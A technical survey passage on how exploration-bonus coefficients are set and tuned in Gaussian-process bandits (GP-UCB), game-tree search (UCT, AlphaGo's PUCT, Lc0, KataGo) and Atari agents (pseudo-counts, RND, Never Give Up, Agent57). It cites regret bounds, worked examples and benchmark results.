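The formula comes from drawing the permitted chance of error, u, uniformly between 0 and 1 instead of fixing it at a small value. The chance that some setting's true value lies above its upper bound is at most (D/2)e^(−β/2). Setting this equal to u gives β = 2 ln(D/2) + 2 ln(1/u), and the last term has that exponential distribution. In some rounds the bounds are probably too low, but averaged over u, the highest upper bound is at least the expected maximum of the function. The regret proof uses only this average, so β doesn't have to grow with t.

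The randomness is essential because GP-UCB with a constant β can have linear expected regret, as Takeno, Inatsu and Karasuyama showed in *Regret Analysis for Randomized Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound* (2024). With a constant β, the learner can abandon the best setting after misleading results, as it can in an ordinary bandit. A random β eventually produces a bonus large enough to bring the learner back. In about one round in 150, β exceeds its minimum by 10 or more.

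*Bayesian Optimization of Robustness Measures Using Randomized GP-UCB-based Algorithms under Input Uncertainty* (Inatsu, 2025) extends the approach to experiments whose settings the user can't control exactly. The fixed β that theory requires is excessively large there too.

### When the function is not a draw from the model

Srinivas and colleagues also proved a guarantee for any fixed function whose roughness, as measured by the kernel, is below a limit B. The schedule is then

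β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ).

In round 1,000 of the paper's simulation, with B = 1, β_t is about 6 million, so √β_t is about 2,400. Later proofs reduced √β_t to B + √(2γ_t + 2 ln(1/δ)), or about 8.4 in the same example. But the γ_t under the square root still makes the bonus grow faster than if the user had fixed all the settings in advance. As in LinUCB, the bonus is wider because earlier errors affect which settings the learner tries next.

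Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) proved in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* that no general formula can avoid this growth. For the proof, they constructed a kernel and a rule for choosing trials that, with probability at least 6/11, make the error at one setting of the same order as the full theoretical width. GP-UCB chooses trials by a different rule, and the question remains open for the squared exponential and Matérn kernels that people normally use. Matérn kernels allow rougher functions, and their parameter ν controls how smooth the functions are.

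A large bonus also wastes evaluations. In *On the Suboptimality of GP-UCB under Polynomial Effective Optimism*, Wang and Zhang (2023) considered a function with one small bump and many other places where a similar bump could be. If the confidence intervals are somewhat wider than they need to be to be valid, GP-UCB keeps returning to those places until their uncertainty is low, and a larger bonus means more visits. They concluded that the poor regret bounds for GP-UCB may be due to the algorithm and not just the proofs.

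The table shows how regret grows for a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and two adjustable quantities, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Growth of regret |
|---|---|
| Best possible | T^0.64 |
| GP-UCB with the usual theoretical bonus | between T^0.74 and T^0.79 |
| GP-UCB with a growing noise setting | T^0.72 |
| UCB with data thinning and elimination | T^0.64 |

The third row comes from *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023), in which Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas let the model's assumed noise variance grow with the number of rounds. Wang and Zhang's lower limit for those settings has the same exponent, so a sharper analysis can't improve the exponent.

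Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi (2026) reached the best possible rate with a modified algorithm in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning*. The learner generates artificial noise with the same variance as the measurement noise, then adds it to one copy of each result and subtracts it from the other. If the measurement noise is normal, the two copies have independent errors. The learner uses one copy to help choose trials and the other to eliminate poor settings, so the intervals for elimination can be narrow. But the bonus for choosing trials is more than twice the usual theoretical one.

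Their experiments, with 4,096 settings in three dimensions, show how large the theoretical bonus is. The final setting recommended by ordinary GP-UCB was about as good as the one from pure uncertainty sampling, which ignores the results when choosing trials. GP-UCB did better only when the researchers gave the model a known function that already marked much of the range as poor. They expect that a smaller, hand-tuned bonus would also help, but did not test one.

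For the original simulation with 1,000 settings, the proposals give the following values in round 1,000.

| Choice of bonus | β | √β |
|---|---|---|
| Function drawn from the model: original schedule | 47 | 6.9 |
| The same schedule divided by 5 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| Function drawn from the model: random β, on average | 14 | 3.8 |
| Any function with B = 1: original schedule | about 6 million | about 2,400 |
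| Any function with B = 1: later formula | 70 | 8.4 |

Random β therefore brings the theoretical bonus to within about 25% of the tuned one, but its guarantee covers only average regret over functions drawn from a correct model. Without that assumption, the theoretical bonus is still almost three times the tuned one, and the difference grows with the number of rounds. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*, a 2025 paper by Iwazaki, proves lower regret for functions drawn from the model, but it uses a prescribed theoretical schedule for β, so it doesn't give users a smaller value.

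## UCT and AlphaGo: optimism in game-tree search

A program that plays Go can simulate tens of thousands of games before each move. But a full-size board offers up to 361 moves per turn, so the program can try only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. Monte Carlo tree search is a method for choosing which ones to try. It stores the positions it has examined in a tree, with the current position at the root, and uses the results so far to guide the next simulated game.

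### One simulated game in UCT

UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees) dates from 2006. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treated every position in the tree as a separate bandit, with the legal moves as its arms. In each position, the program selects the move with the highest value of

average + C√(ln t / N),

where t is the number of visits to the position and N is the number of times the program has tried the move there. The exploration constant C is the square root of the multiplier ρ, so UCB1's bonus corresponds to a C of √2, or about 1.41.

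Suppose the program has visited a position 100 times and can choose among three moves.

| Move | Tries | Wins | Average | Total, C = 0.2 | Total, C = 1.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 42 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Y | 25 | 13 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.13 |
| Z | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 1.76 |

With the small constant, the program selects X again, and with the large one it tries Z for the sixth time. The choice switches when C is about 0.28.

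The program repeats this selection in each position that follows, taking the opponent's side on the opponent's turns, until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree. It adds that position to the tree and evaluates it, which in early Go programs meant playing random moves to the end of the game. Finally, it updates the record of every move along the path. If it selected Z and lost the game, Z's average drops from 0.40 to 0.33. When time runs out, the program plays the root move with the best average.

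### Why UCB1's guarantee does not carry over

The proof for UCB1 assumes that each arm's rewards are independent and have a fixed mean. In a tree, the rewards from a move also depend on how well the program chooses later moves, which improves as the search goes on. Suppose a move has two follow-ups, one that always wins and one that always loses. The program tries both at first, so the move's early average is about ½, although its true value is 1. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't cover this shortfall, because it comes from poor choices further down the tree rather than random noise.

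Kocsis and Szepesvári expected this drift and tried to show that a larger constant would make up for it. They worked up from the bottom of the tree, arguing that if the averages below a position settle quickly enough, the average at that position does too. They concluded that, for problems with D steps and rewards of up to 1 per step, a bonus D times as large makes the chance of choosing the wrong move at the root go to zero.

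Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found a gap in this argument. The argument requires large deviations in regret to be exponentially rare at every level of the tree, but the lemma used to show this assumes a kind of independence that the search results don't have. Even in an ordinary bandit, UCB1's regret has a heavier tail than the argument allows.

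### A tree that hides its best branch

The drift can have extreme effects. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a tree with D steps, where the program can stop or go on at each step. With ten steps, stopping at the first gives a reward of 0.9, stopping at the second gives 0.8, and so on down to 0 for stopping at the tenth. Going on all ten times gives a reward of 1. The rewards have no noise.

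In each new position, the program tries stopping first. Until it finds the reward of 1, the most it has received from going on is the reward for stopping at the next position, which is 0.1 less than the reward for stopping now. The program therefore goes on only if the bonus for going on is at least 0.1 larger than the bonus for stopping. With UCB1's bonus, a program that has gone on m times from a position goes on again only after visiting that position at least e^(m/200) times. When m is 1,000, the program has already made enough visits, but when m is 5,000, it needs about 72 billion.

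This condition applies at every step, so the required number of visits grows rapidly toward the first position. Before the program can find the best reward, it must visit the tenth position once, the ninth 3 times, and the ones before that at least 7, 16, 39, 101, 306 and 1,358 times. The second position needs about 36,600 visits and the first more than 10^79. A program that checked all 1,024 paths one by one would find the reward in at most 1,024 games. With C = 10 instead of 1.41, UCT would try both choices almost equally often and, by a rough calculation, find the reward after about 2,000 simulated games.

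Coquelin and Munos call UCT "too optimistic" in such cases, but they mean that it explores too little. In bandit terms, the bonus is too small, because a move's average plus its bonus can stay below its true value for a very long time.

For deeper trees, they concluded that the number of simulated games grows like a tower of exponentials, e^(e^(e^…)), with one more level for each added step. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, found an oversight in that proof for rewards between 0 and 1. The count does not grow exponentially while it is small compared with D², so the tower has fewer levels than the original proof stated. Its height still grows in proportion to D once D is large.

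### Bonuses larger than the logarithmic one

Shah and colleagues repaired the convergence proof by replacing the logarithm with a power of t. Their bonus is a constant times

t^(1/4) / √N.

After t = 10,000 visits to a position, t^(1/4) is 10, while the corresponding part of UCB1's bonus, √(2 ln t), is 4.3. After 100 million visits, the values are 100 and 6.1. The convergence proof for the t^(1/4) bonus assumes only that the chance of a large error in an average falls like a power of the error's size. If this holds for the moves below a position, it also holds for the position itself, so the argument can be repeated up the tree. The exponent shrinks to less than a quarter of its previous value at each level, so the constants in the error bound depend heavily on the tree's depth. For a fixed depth, the search error in the root's estimated value shrinks like 1/√n after n simulated games.

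Convergence can still be slow. Coquelin and Munos had already tried a bonus of the same form, with the constant set to 1. On the ten-step tree, this bonus reduces the minimum number of simulated games from 10^79 to about 18,000. But with 40 steps, Orseau and Munos's formula gives a lower bound of 2^65,536 games for the same bonus, far more than the 2^40 paths in the tree.

To avoid such delays, Coquelin and Munos proposed a bonus that grows exponentially with the number of steps remaining. It makes every upper bound valid with high probability, and the bound on regret grows only like √n, but it causes severe over-exploration. For the first move in a ten-step tree, the bonus is about 4,800 times an ordinary confidence interval. Suppose one first move always leads to a reward of 0 and the other always leads to a reward of 1. With a 5 percent chance of error, the bonus for each move stays above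 1, the full difference between the rewards, until the program has tried that move about 2.5 billion times.

They also analysed a search that treats each complete path as an arm. The rewards of a path don't drift, so an ordinary-sized bonus is valid. But even with only two moves per position, the number of arms doubles with every added step.

### Small constants in Go programs

Go programs did well with bonuses that no proof supports. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that the worst-case results don't explain why UCT succeeds at Go with so few simulated games. Kocsis and Szepesvári had tested UCT on random game trees, where it found the correct move after trying about as many paths as alpha-beta search, an exact method that skips branches that can't affect the result. That number grows roughly like B^(D/2) for trees with B moves per position and D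 steps, which is the square root of the total number of paths.

In those tests, they made the bonus smaller for positions further from the root. A move with 25 tries in 100 visits got a bonus of 0.43 at the root, but about 0.18 near the end of the game. For a sailing problem with larger total costs, they multiplied the bonus by 10, and UCT needed fewer samples than two rival planning methods.

Wang and Gelly tested the constant directly in MoGo, the first Go program to use UCT. In *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, they started from the bonus in UCB1-Tuned, which corresponds to a C of at most ½, and multiplied it by a factor p. MoGo then played 100 to 300 games per setting on a 9×9 board against GnuGo, a traditional Go program.

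| p | Largest C | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 3% |
| 0.55 | 0.28 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 36% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 42% |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 28% |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 30% |
| 6.0 | 3 | 20% |

Most of these percentages have a standard error of 3 to 5 points, so the exact location of the peak is uncertain. UCB1's own constant would be close to the row for p = 3. A bonus five times the best one halved the win rate, and a bonus 1/24 of the best one made MoGo lose nearly every game.

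Wang and Gelly also changed the rule that the program must try every move once before comparing them. Many positions deep in the tree get fewer visits than they have legal moves, so under that rule the program would never return to a good move there. They gave each untried move a fixed value, called first-play urgency. If a tried move's average plus bonus is higher than this value, the program selects it again before trying the others. MoGo won 45 percent of its games with a first-play urgency of 1.0, compared with 37.5 percent at 1.4 and 36 percent at 0.8.

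The best exploration constant fell to zero when MoGo's developers added a second source of information, rapid action value estimation (RAVE). RAVE scores a move using all the simulated games in which the player makes it, whether immediately or later. A single game therefore provides information about dozens of moves. With 3,000 simulated games per move, RAVE raised MoGo's win rate against a newer GnuGo from 24 percent to between 50 and 60 percent.

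With RAVE, the estimate for a move that the program neglects in the current position can recover without a bonus, because the move still appears later in other simulated games, whereas a greedy bandit learner gets no new results for an arm it has dropped. The RAVE estimate is biased, because a move that is good later may be bad now, so MoGo gradually shifts weight to the ordinary average as results accumulate. The developers tested only up to tens of thousands of games per move and thought a bonus might help again with millions. Chaslot, Fiter and colleagues later gave MoGo a different exploration term, which combines RAVE's scores with expert rules and patterns from recorded games (*Adding expert knowledge and exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*).

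### AlphaGo's rule and the neural network's prior

AlphaGo, which DeepMind published in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero use a neural network to suggest moves. For each legal move, the network gives a prior P, its estimate of the probability that the move is the best. A second output estimates who will win, and in AlphaZero this replaces the random games. The selection rule, known as PUCT, picks the move with the highest value of

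average + c · P · √t / (1 + N).

Suppose c is 1 and the program has tried move Z 5 times in 100 visits, as before. Z's bonus is 0.58 if the network gives it a prior of 0.35, and 0.017 if the prior is 0.01. In UCT, Z's bonus would be the same in both cases. PUCT's bonus also grows faster with t than UCT's and shrinks faster with N. It isn't the upper end of a confidence interval, and the proof by Shah and colleagues doesn't cover it, although they point out that it also uses a power of t instead of a logarithm.

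PUCT can also miss the best branch of Coquelin and Munos's tree for an extremely long time. Orseau and Munos assumed that the network gives both choices a prior of ½ at every step. By their formula, with 20 steps and c = 4, PUCT needs at least 2^256 (about 10^77) simulated games to find the best branch, although the tree has only about a million paths. The search would be shorter if the network gave continuing a higher prior, and even longer if it favoured stopping.

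In real games, the search can miss a good move that has a tiny prior. The documentation for KataGo, an open-source Go program, shows a position where an older network gave the correct move a prior of 0.008 percent. If c is 1.1, the network's favourite move has a prior of 70 percent, and the correct move starts with a value 0.05 below the favourite's, the program would first try the correct move after about 340,000 visits.

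Training can make this worse, because the network learns its priors from earlier searches. If the searches keep undervaluing a move, its prior can shrink almost to zero. AlphaZero-style programs therefore replace a quarter of the prior at the root with random noise during training, which in Go gives about ten random moves an extra 2.5 percent each. With that much prior, the program in the example would try the correct move after about 40 visits. KataGo also flattens the root's priors slightly, so that a move keeps its prior unless the search finds evidence against it.

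### Tuning the constant in chess and Go engines

Developers choose c by playing matches, and the results depend on the length of the search. Silver (2018), in *cPUCT=3.0 is +66 Elo*, compared two values in Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. In 254 games of five minutes per side, c = 3.0 beat c = 1.7 by 57 wins to 28, with 169 draws, an advantage of 40 Elo rating points. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64 percent.

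In the same discussion, Gian-Carlo Pascutto reported the opposite result for another version of the program. In fast games with about 2,000 visits per move, a value equivalent to 1.2 beat one equivalent to 3.0 by 82 wins to 6, with 12 draws. Silver's version searched faster and had more time, so one explanation is that longer searches need a larger constant. Pascutto suggested that, if so, the bonus should grow faster with t.

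Lc0 now makes c itself grow, according to the formula

c = c₀ + f · ln(1 + t/b).

*Understanding CPuct settings in Lc0 v0.19.1* (Jupiter, 2018) gives the December 2018 defaults as c₀ = 3.0, f = 2.0 and b = 19,652. LCZero's *Engine parameters* gives more recent defaults of c₀ = 1.75, f = 3.89 and b = 38,739. For a match against Stockfish, LCZero lists c₀ = 2.242, f = 3.973 and b = 45,669. The table shows the resulting values of c.

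| Visits to the position | Defaults, 2018 | More recent defaults | 2023 final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 100,000 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.9 | 14.5 | 14.7 |

The newer settings explore less in short searches and more in very long ones. A forum thread, *Crazy good LTC Kiudee "mod" setting just by adjusting CPuct*, reports that another tuned set, with c₀ = 2.147, gained 49 Elo over the defaults of the time in 500 games with about 20,000 positions per move. That set also changed the first-play urgency and flattened the priors, so the gain can't be credited to c alone.

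KataGo's developers argue that no fixed exploration constant c can be right for a whole game. Like UCB's bonus, c has to match the scale of the rewards, and the differences in value between moves vary between positions. KataGo therefore multiplies c by roughly the standard deviation of the results in each position, so it explores more in a violent fight than in a calm opening. The first version to do this was about 75 Elo stronger than the one before. About 25 of those points could have come from choosing a better fixed constant. The other 50 came from the new scaling and a second change, which gives less weight to evaluations the network marks as uncertain.

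In *Generation and Evaluation of Exploration Terms for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Cazenave searched for better formulas instead of better constants. In his Go program, which has a very small network, the best c for ordinary PUCT was 0.2. He then used a computer to evaluate 99,571 formulas in which the bonus rises with the prior and falls with the number of tries. One of them replaces 0.2√t with t^(1/4), which makes the bonus larger than PUCT's until a position has about 625 visits.

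With 128 simulated continuations per move, this formula won 53 percent of 800 games against PUCT when the program used it only at the root, but 44 percent when used throughout the tree. The standard error is about 1.8 points, so the loss is clearer than the gain. Most positions below the root have only a few visits, and the formula's bonus at those positions is three to five times PUCT's. With 1,024 continuations, the formula's win rate when used only at the root fell to 47.5 percent.

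For positions with at most four visits, the best formula he found depends almost entirely on the prior and hardly at all on how often the program has tried each move. These positions account for nearly half of all visits in a search with 256 continuations. A program that used this formula there and PUCT elsewhere won 53 to 55 percent of its games at all four search lengths he tested.

KataGo's developers also put optimism into the prior. They trained a second set of priors mainly on positions where the player soon did much better than the network had predicted. These priors favour moves that could turn out surprisingly well, so the search tries them sooner without needing a larger bonus for every other move. Using them for both players gained between 40 and 90 Elo, depending on the other settings.

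## Novelty bonuses in Atari games

An agent learning an Atari video game usually gets only the screen image and the score. Unlike a Go program, which knows the rules and can simulate a move before playing it, the agent has to learn what each action does by playing. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard collection for this research, has 60 Atari 2600 games. In many of them, random actions soon earn a few points, and the agent can improve from there. Montezuma's Revenge is much harder. To leave the first of the 24 rooms on the first level, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and go back to open a door. Early agents hardly ever scored a point, so they had almost nothing to learn from.

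In a problem with few states, the designer can add a bonus of β/√n for an action tried n times in a given state, as in MBIE-EB. In a video game, n is almost always zero because the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. Even an enemy moving one pixel to the left creates a new state. Nearly every screen therefore gets the same bonus, which doesn't help the agent choose where to explore.

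### Pseudo-counts

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) replaces n with a pseudo-count, an estimate of how often the agent has seen screens like the current one. This estimate comes from a density model, which learns to assign a probability to each screen. The paper's model, CTS, shrinks the screen to 42 by 42 grey pixels and predicts each pixel from its neighbours, mostly those above and to the left.

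Suppose the model gives a screen the probability p, and would give it p′ after seeing it once more. If the model simply kept a tally of N occurrences among n screens, p would be N/n and p′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count,

N̂ = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p).

If seeing a frame once more doubles the probability the model assigns to it from 0.001 to 0.002, the pseudo-count is about 1. If the probability rises only to 0.0011, the pseudo-count is about 10, because the model had little left to learn about that frame.

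The bonus is

β / √(N̂ + 0.01),

and a coarse search led to β = 0.05. A completely new screen therefore earns 0.5, a screen with a pseudo-count of 1 earns 0.05, and one with a pseudo-count of 100 earns 0.005. Atari agents commonly treat any larger reward in the game as 1, so two completely new screens are worth as much as scoring once.

Bellemare and colleagues checked the pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the other side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings, although the cars were in different places each time. But the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts. If a pseudo-count is 100 times too low, the bonus is 10 times too large, so β also has to correct for the density model's errors, and a value derived for exact counts would not suit pseudo-counts.

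They also tried a bonus proportional to 1/N̂, the form Kolter and Ng used in BEB. Across the 60 games, the square-root bonus did better after 200 million frames. They suspect the 1/N̂ bonus shrinks too abruptly.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, estimated novelty without a density model. Random network distillation (RND) uses two neural networks that each turn a screen s into a list of numbers. The first network, f, keeps its random starting weights for ever. The second, f̂, learns to reproduce the first one's output on the screens that the agent visits. The bonus is the squared error,

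‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖².

The error is small for screens that resemble earlier ones and large for unfamiliar ones. In a test with handwritten digits, the researchers trained the second network mostly on zeros, and its error on another digit fell as they added examples of that digit.

The raw error varies between games and over time, so Burda and colleagues divide it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the agent's accumulated bonuses. They give the game's rewards a coefficient of 2 and the bonus a coefficient of 1, which corresponds to β = ½. The agent also estimates the future value of rewards and bonuses separately. The estimate for rewards stops when a game ends, but the estimate for bonuses continues into the next game, where the agent can still find new screens. If losing a game also cut off future bonuses, the agent might avoid every risky move that could lead to a new room.

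### The scores on Montezuma's Revenge

After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with a pseudo-count bonus had visited 15 rooms, and the same agent without a bonus had visited two. The average score with the bonus was 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run consistently reached 6,600. Two years later, random network distillation (RND) averaged 8,152, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. One longer RND run visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500.

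Only part of this improvement is due to RND. Burda and colleagues trained their agents for nearly two billion frames, about 20 times as many as in the earlier work, and even without a bonus the same agent scored 2,497. By 2019 another method, Go-Explore, had reached 400,000.

The bonuses had mixed effects on other games. RND raised the score on Venture from 0 to 1,859, made little difference on Gravitar and Solaris, and earned no points on Pitfall!. A different agent, A3C, failed to do at least 50 percent better than random play on 15 games. When Bellemare and colleagues added pseudo-counts to it, that number fell to 10. Its score rose from 47 to 5,476 on Kangaroo but fell from 34,363 to 8,706 on Up 'n Down.

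### Sixty games with the same coefficient

Researchers usually tuned their bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge and then tested them on a few similar games. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested bonuses on all 60 games. They added each of four bonuses to the same agent, Rainbow, and kept its other settings fixed. Two of the bonuses used pseudo-counts from different density models, the third was RND, and the fourth, ICM, used the error in predicting an action's effect. For comparison, they also trained Rainbow with ε-greedy exploration and with NoisyNets, which adds adjustable random noise to the network's weights and gives no bonus. They trained each agent for 200 million frames per game and averaged the results over five runs.

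| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts (CTS) | RND | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 5,199 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,246 | 1,338 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 19,422 | 4,340 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 27,028 | 11,821 | 20,898 |
| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 2,229 | 3,232 | 9,719 |
| Up 'n Down | 38,976 | 14,959 | 22,559 | 43,346 |

With equal training, RND was hardly better on Montezuma's Revenge than the older pseudo-counts. By final score alone, RND beat ε-greedy on 25 of the 60 games and lost on 34, CTS won on 18 and lost on 41, and NoisyNets won on 44. Many of the differences are small given only five runs, so these counts are a rough guide, but they show no sign of a general benefit from the bonuses. Even on the games other than Montezuma's Revenge that researchers had classed as hard to explore, ε-greedy did about as well as the bonuses.

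Taïga and colleagues then retuned CTS and RND on five other games, mostly easy ones. Scores improved on those five, but not on easy games outside the set. The best β dropped from 0.0005 to 0.0001 for CTS and stayed at 0.00005 for RND. Each was the smallest value tried for that method in the new search, so the best β for the five games may be even lower, or zero.

With β = 0, the agent uses plain ε-greedy. Someone who could choose β separately for each game, including zero, would therefore rarely have to do worse than ε-greedy, but using one value for all games removes that assurance. The coefficient doesn't carry over between agents either. Bellemare and colleagues chose 0.05 for CTS on Montezuma's Revenge, while Taïga and colleagues chose 0.0005 with nearly the same bonus formula.

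The coefficient may not be the only problem. Rainbow replays surprising experiences more often, so it can learn from a rare reward without a bonus to bring it back to the same place. Taïga and colleagues suggest that this makes part of the bonus redundant. When they extended training to a billion frames, only RND improved on any of the hard games, and only on Montezuma's Revenge. They suspect the bonuses had shrunk to almost nothing by then.

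### Too much novelty and too little

If the bonus coefficient is too large, the agent earns more from novelty than from playing well. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent has rarely seen them.

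A source of random images can keep an agent watching indefinitely. Suppose the bonus is the error in predicting the next screen, and the agent finds a television that shows static. It can never predict the static, so the bonus never shrinks, and watching television may earn a larger bonus than exploring the next room. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. An agent of this kind had the same problem in Montezuma's Revenge. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent standing at the border between two rooms couldn't predict which room it would be in next. It went back and forth across the border and scored 400 on average, against 8,152 for random network distillation (RND) with otherwise the same method.

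RND avoids this version of the problem because f always gives the same output for the same screen. If the agent only alternates between two rooms, f̂ can learn the outputs for both. But random images that keep changing are still novel to RND. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, built a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step. An agent with the RND bonus learned not to walk into the walls, which would have ended the game. It didn't explore, though, because moving between two squares already produced new images.

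A smaller β doesn't solve the problem, because it also reduces the bonus for new rooms. The agent needs a bonus that separates noise from things it can learn, much as bandits require separating noise from drift. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) bases its bonus on learning progress. Static is as hard to predict after a thousand viewings as after ten, so progress stops and the bonus disappears. Burda and colleagues had avoided earlier methods of this kind because they took too much computation.

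If the coefficient is too small, the agent may never reach the first reward. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) gives an example from a game in which reaching a goal earns 1 point. In a version that also included a penalty, agents without a bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps, while agents with a bonus reached it within the first few thousand. Even a bonus 0.3 times the size of the penalty, one of the two tested, was enough.

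The same experiments show that the useful range can be narrow. A coefficient of 0.03 did best in a search on the game MysteryPath. Raising it to 0.1 in the two cases where the bonus had helped most made both types of agent fail completely.

A coefficient can be both too large and too small in the same game. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to save two keys for the last two doors, although using them earlier would earn an immediate reward. RND's bonus was large enough to keep the agent jumping over skulls, but too small to make up for the points it would lose by saving the keys.

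### Never Give Up: 32 coefficients in one network

Badia and colleagues avoided choosing a single β. Their agent, Never Give Up (NGU), learns 32 policies at once, each trained on

game reward + β × bonus

with a different β. The values run from 0 to 0.3, with about a third of them below 0.01 and another third above 0.29. A single neural network represents all 32 policies and receives the number of the current policy as an input. During training, 256 copies of the agent play in parallel, each with a fixed β, so every policy gets about the same amount of practice. For the final test, the agent uses the policy with β = 0, which tries only to score.

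NGU's bonus is the product of two parts. The first is approximately 1/√n, where n measures how many similar situations the agent has already met in the current episode. This memory starts empty in each new episode, so the bonus never fades out completely. The second is a factor between 1 and 5, based on RND, which is larger for screens that are new over the whole of training. To ignore noise, NGU compares screens using a network trained to predict which action the agent took between one screen and the next. Wall colours don't help with that prediction, and in the maze with changing colours NGU learned to explore each branch and then turn back.

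Results on Pong show why the policy with β = 0 matters. NGU with a single policy and β = 0.3 lost by an average of 9.4 points, no better than an agent trained on the bonus alone, which lost by 8.4. With 32 policies, including the one with β = 0, NGU won by 19.6 points.

The researchers also varied the largest β in the family. The table gives average scores over three runs, in thousands except for Pong.

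| Largest β | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 40.6 | 20.3 |
| 0.3 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 100.0 | 19.6 |
| 0.5 | 11.3 | 1.3 | 44.5 | 16.8 |

A value of 0.3 did best on average across the three games that are hard to explore, but on Solaris and Venture both 0.2 and 0.5 did better. The large difference on Private Eye comes from only two rewards of about 30,000 points each, the only big ones left beyond 40,000 points. The choice of value mattered much less on the five games with frequent rewards, probably because the policy with β = 0 could learn from the score alone.

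Other ablations, in which the researchers removed or changed one part of the agent at a time, gave these results.

- With two policies instead of 32, the score on Pitfall! fell from 8,400 to about zero, and on Private Eye from 100,000 to 40,600. Montezuma's Revenge showed no loss.
- Without the RND factor, the score on Montezuma's Revenge fell from 10,400 to 3,000, but the score on Pitfall! hardly changed.

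NGU beat the human benchmark on 51 of 57 games and was the first agent to earn points on Pitfall! without human demonstrations or other special help. But training took 35 billion frames, and exploration lowered its scores on games that didn't need it. NGU scored 533 on Breakout and 68,700 on Beam Rider, while R2D2, the agent it is based on, scored 838 and 188,200. Badia and colleagues think that learning about the bonus interferes with learning about the score, because all the policies share a network.

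### Agent57: a bandit that chooses the coefficient

NGU spends as much time on useless policies as on useful ones. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) uses a bandit algorithm to divide the time instead. Each of the bandit's 32 arms is a policy with its own β and discount factor. At the start of each episode, the algorithm picks the policy that the agent will follow until the end. The arm's reward is the episode's game score, without any bonus, so the algorithm favours the β that leads to the most points.

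Ordinary UCB would adapt too slowly, because a policy that scores nothing at first may be the best one a day later. Agent57 therefore uses a sliding-window version of UCB. Each copy of the agent that plays during training runs its own bandit, which uses only the last 160 episodes, or five per arm on average. In half of the episodes, the bandit picks an arm at random instead. Badia and colleagues expected large values of β to be useful early in training and small ones later.

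The bandit can also choose the policy for the final test. This matters on Montezuma's Revenge, where NGU's most exploratory policy scored higher than the one with β = 0.

Agent57 also splits the value estimate in two,

total value = value of the score + β × value of the bonus,

and gives each part its own network. The two kinds of reward can differ greatly in size and noise, and a single network had trouble learning their sum. The split made training more stable over a wide range of bonus sizes.

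Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. The result doesn't show how much the bandit contributed, because Badia and colleagues also let the agent plan further ahead and train on longer stretches of play. They found that longer stretches alone helped R2D2 on Solaris.

The bandit can't help choose β until the agent scores its first points, because every policy has a score of zero before then. The agent has to reach that first reward by trying all the policies, so the family must already contain a β that is large enough.

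### Other automatic adjustments

A simpler approach is to scale the bonus to match the rewards. In *Adventurer* (2025), the agent subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, adds the average game reward and divides by the standard deviation of the bonus. This keeps the bonus and the reward on a similar scale whether a game gives single points or thousands. The user still decides how much the agent explores by setting β, which multiplies the result.

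The designer can also reduce the coefficient over time. According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a bonus that persists can make the agent keep exploring what it already understands, and can leave it with a final policy that isn't the best for the real reward. But if the coefficient follows a fixed schedule, it can reach zero before the agent finds its first reward, which leaves the agent with neither a bonus nor a reward to learn from.

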